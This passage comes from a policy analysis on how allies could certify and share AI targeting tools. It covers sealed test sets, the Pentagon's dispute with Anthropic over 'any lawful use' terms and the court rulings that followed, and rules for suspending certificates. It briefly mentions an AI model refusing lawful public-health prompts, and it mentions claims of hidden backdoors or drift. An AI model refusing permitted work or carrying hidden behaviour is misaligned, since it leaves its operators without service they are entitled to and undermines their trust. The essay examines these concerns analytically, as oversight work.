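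The memorandum puts most of the pressure on officials who want to refuse approval. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that they must sign an explanation and send it to the Pentagon's counter-drone task force. Approvers must also use documents from any other service or federal agency that has already cleared the same component, configuration or use case. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that, under a revised version dated 5 November, officials are to record delays and denials as a "risk of inaction". The reported corrections concern which lawyers handle legal reviews, so the rule on material changes presumably still stands.

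This arrangement has a good chance of working because the services share a superior and a store of evidence. The task force will keep technical data, hazard assessments and approved safety measures for all of them (Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). If the Army and Navy disagree about whether a change is material, the defence secretary can decide. In November, five federal departments also agreed on a process for evaluating counter-drone technology before they deploy it (Singsit (2026), in *US agencies form ‘whole-of-government’ pact to counter drone threats*). Those departments all answer to one president, but nobody has similar authority over A and B.

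Even one department can have trouble keeping its rules consistent. The DoD Inspector General (2026) found more than 20 Pentagon documents on using counter-drone equipment in the United States and its territories. Most were secret, and some contradicted one another. Allies writing separate and partly secret annexes should expect at least as much confusion.

The memorandum does not cover headquarters targeting software, but allies could borrow its shared store of test results and its interim approvals, which officials may limit in time or attach conditions to. For example, B could approve version 2 for open country immediately and keep version 1 for wooded areas. But allies should reverse the memorandum's burden of proof and treat a new model as a new risk until tests show otherwise.

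### Evidence that the owner wants to keep

To judge whether A's results apply to its own forces, B needs to know something about how A obtained them. If most of the training pictures showed launchers in snow, B should be wary of using the tool in summer. But the pictures, like legal reviews and provenance records, may contain trade secrets or reveal what A's satellites can see.

Failure cases are even more useful to B, but they would also show an enemy how to hide launchers. Test conditions, such as light and weather, are usually less sensitive, although camera angles could reveal how high A's drones fly.

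B can manage without some of this. In the Anthropic case, the Pentagon conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and it evaluates such models by their outputs. B could evaluate the tool the same way if A let B use it. But a problem may appear only with a rare kind of image or an unusual phrase, and testers who know nothing about the training data will not know where to look for it.

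Joint testing would give B the most information. Testers from both countries would run the tool on images from both, and B's officers would review some of the nominations. B's staff would see failures as they happened, so A might allow joint testing only for its closest partners.

A might find it easier to accept an observer. B would send one engineer with a security clearance, who could tell B's ministry whether the test matched its description but could not take any images home. The observer should also see how A chose the images, because A could otherwise leave out the difficult ones and still run the test as described. B would still rely on one person's judgment, and a later government in B might want more than that.

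A sealed test set lets B have the tool tested without examining the model or showing its own images to the supplier. B collects and labels the images, and a test centre that both states trust runs the tool on them using a computer with no outside connection. The centre releases only the scores, broken down by condition. Because the supplier never sees the images, it cannot train its model on them.

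B's secret test becomes less reliable with repeated use, because a supplier can keep submitting versions until one passes. Suppose a model that should fail has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the supplier submits ten such versions and their results are independent, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will pass. B should therefore limit the number of attempts and regularly replace the images. The test can also reveal only the kinds of failure that B thought to include. A could help by disclosing categories of failure, such as "weak under trees", while keeping the images secret.

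A sealed test of the image model and an observer at the trials with officers would be a reasonable minimum for most allies. An ally that refused both would be asking others to accept its certificate on trust.

### "Any lawful use"

Suppliers as well as governments control a targeting tool. The January memorandum directed Pentagon officials to use AI models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". It also gave them 180 days, until early July, to put "any lawful use" wording into contracts for AI services. Anthropic, whose models the Pentagon was already using for national security work, would not accept that wording without exceptions.

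The two sides had been negotiating since autumn 2025. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic's terms already allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. The company agreed to drop most of its remaining restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave it three days to accept all lawful uses, and it refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and on 3 March Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk.

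These terms would probably have allowed the launcher tool, because a commander approves each target. They could have become an obstacle if the headquarters had changed one setting so that the software attacked unless an officer objected.

The government argues that armed forces cannot depend on a company that decides which lawful missions its software will support. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". He also warned of hidden biases, backdoors and "drift", in which a model gets worse as the company introduces new data. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), a statement from a think tank that supports the government's side, argues more modestly that a critical supplier creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control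 over lawful military uses of its technology.

Anthropic replied that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that the company could not interfere with operations. It cannot access, alter or shut down a deployed model, or see the Pentagon's prompts. During the negotiations it offered a clause denying that it had any right to "control or veto" lawful operational decisions, according to sworn testimony in *Anthropic vs DoW 6 the court rules*. It also offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

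The courts have split. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the district court in California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for the company's public criticism. She also found that Anthropic was not a supply chain risk as defined in one procurement statute, which refers to sabotage by an "adversary". By then the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic had backdoor access to deployed models.

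On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation of Anthropic under a different statute. That law covers "any person" who may "manipulate" a product. The majority held that Anthropic did this when it trained restrictions into Claude, and that its motive did not matter (National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*). The judges accepted that a critical defence system might "fail to engage" as expected. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had meant to stop sabotage by foreign adversaries, not to punish an American company that openly built in safety restrictions (MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*).

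On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider the September ruling, arguing that it could reach "every government contractor" (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) says the full court will probably take the case, but the court does not appear to have decided by 5 December. For now the ruling stands, so the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems.

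Anthropic has the stronger case on models that the Pentagon has already deployed, since nobody has shown how the company could change one during a battle. The government's concern is more reasonable for the next model. If Anthropic trained it to refuse certain requests, it might refuse at a bad moment. This happened in civilian use in 2025, when a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, until Anthropic and its partners arranged suitable access.

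But testers can look for refusals before deployment by giving the model several hundred lawful tasks and counting how many it declines. Judge Lin noted that the government's record did not explain why its own tests would not be enough to find drift or hidden biases. Allies should include refusals in their certificates, whatever they think of Anthropic's restrictions. B might even want the model to refuse some tasks, and would need to know if a new version stopped refusing them.

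### When the supplier or the government changes its mind

A certificate for one version protects B well against a supplier that quietly changes the model, as long as someone can confirm which version is running. If A holds the model on its own computers, its engineers can compare a digital fingerprint of the file with the one on the certificate. They cannot do this if the model runs in the supplier's data centre. Allies should therefore require a fixed copy under military control, which would also prevent the supplier from switching it off.

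A certificate does not oblige anyone to keep the model in service. After the March designation, the Pentagon gave its components 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. Michael said in June that the department had completed about two-thirds of the transition, according to MeriTalk, and Lin's later ruling did not require it to go back to those products. A tool that used Claude to summarise nominations would now need another company's model, so testers would have to check the summaries again. An ally that had certified the same tool would have to retest it because of an American contract dispute, even if the old model had performed perfectly. Allies could prepare by certifying a second model in advance.

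Changes to permitted uses are harder to detect, because they may not alter any file on the computer. The January memorandum created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive requirements not set by statute. The memorandum lists testing and certification among the possible "blockers". Most American rules on human oversight are policy rather than statute, including Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon is rewriting. The memorandum does not specifically mention waiving oversight rules, and it may have been aimed mainly at slow network approvals. But the Arms Control Association took the "any lawful use" order to imply that the department would reassess its earlier restraints.

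A defence official told NOTUS (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*) that responsibility for lawful use rests with the human operator and the chain of command, not with the software. That is legally correct, and it is why B needs to know what A's operators have to do. If B accepted A's nominations because A's officers always open the original image, a new order from A's ministry could remove B's reason for accepting them overnight. B may also have relied on the supplier's terms to prevent autonomous attacks, and an "any lawful use" contract would remove those terms.

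The certificate should therefore state whether each condition depends on a software lock, a contract, a policy or a statute, so that B can see who has the power to change it. Unless A promises to report such changes, B should rely on the certificate for the software's performance and make its own arrangements for the human check.

### Rules for suspension and withdrawal

Suppose A decides that its officers no longer have to open the original image. This does not change the image model's accuracy. If the allies withdrew the whole certificate, they would also take the tool away from C, whose officers still open every image. It would make more sense to keep the core of the certificate, suspend A's annex and let B stop counting A's approvals as a check.

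State A would have to notify its allies before the change, or within hours in an emergency. It may not want to, especially if the new rule is secret. The Pentagon, for instance, did not announce its new targeting doctrine in April. To get around this, allies could have each state confirm weekly that its annex still describes what its officers do. If State A could no longer truthfully confirm this, it would stay silent and its annex would lapse, without State A having to reveal the new rule. Weekly confirmation would be a nuisance, but easier to enforce than a promise to report every policy change.

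Any state should be able to suspend its own reliance on the certificate immediately, without permission or proof. Under the counter-drone memorandum, by contrast, the official who refuses has to justify the delay. The difference is reasonable, because B would be legally responsible for an attack by its own aircraft. But governments can misuse a suspension. Lin found that the American government had used a security designation to punish a critic, and an ally could similarly suspend its reliance on a certificate to gain leverage in a trade dispute. B should therefore have to give a written reason within a few days. Only the authority that issued the core should be able to withdraw it, because withdrawal would affect everyone, but any ally should be able to demand a retest.

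The rules also have to cover targets that are already in the system. If A's new policy takes effect at noon, the shared list might contain 60 targets that A's officers approved that morning and 25 that they approved in the afternoon. B can tell the two groups apart only if each record shows which version of A's policy applied when the target was approved. B's software should block strikes on the 25 until B's own staff have checked them. It should not automatically recall an aircraft if B's staff have already confirmed the target.

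Some policy changes do not require a suspension. If A tightened its rules to require a second source, its officers could follow the new rule by hand while engineers tested the lock, and nobody else would have to stop. When a state does suspend part of the certificate, it should name the test or policy change that would end the suspension and set a review date. If A later restored the image check, its test centre would have to show that the approval lock enforced the check again, but would not have to retest the image model.
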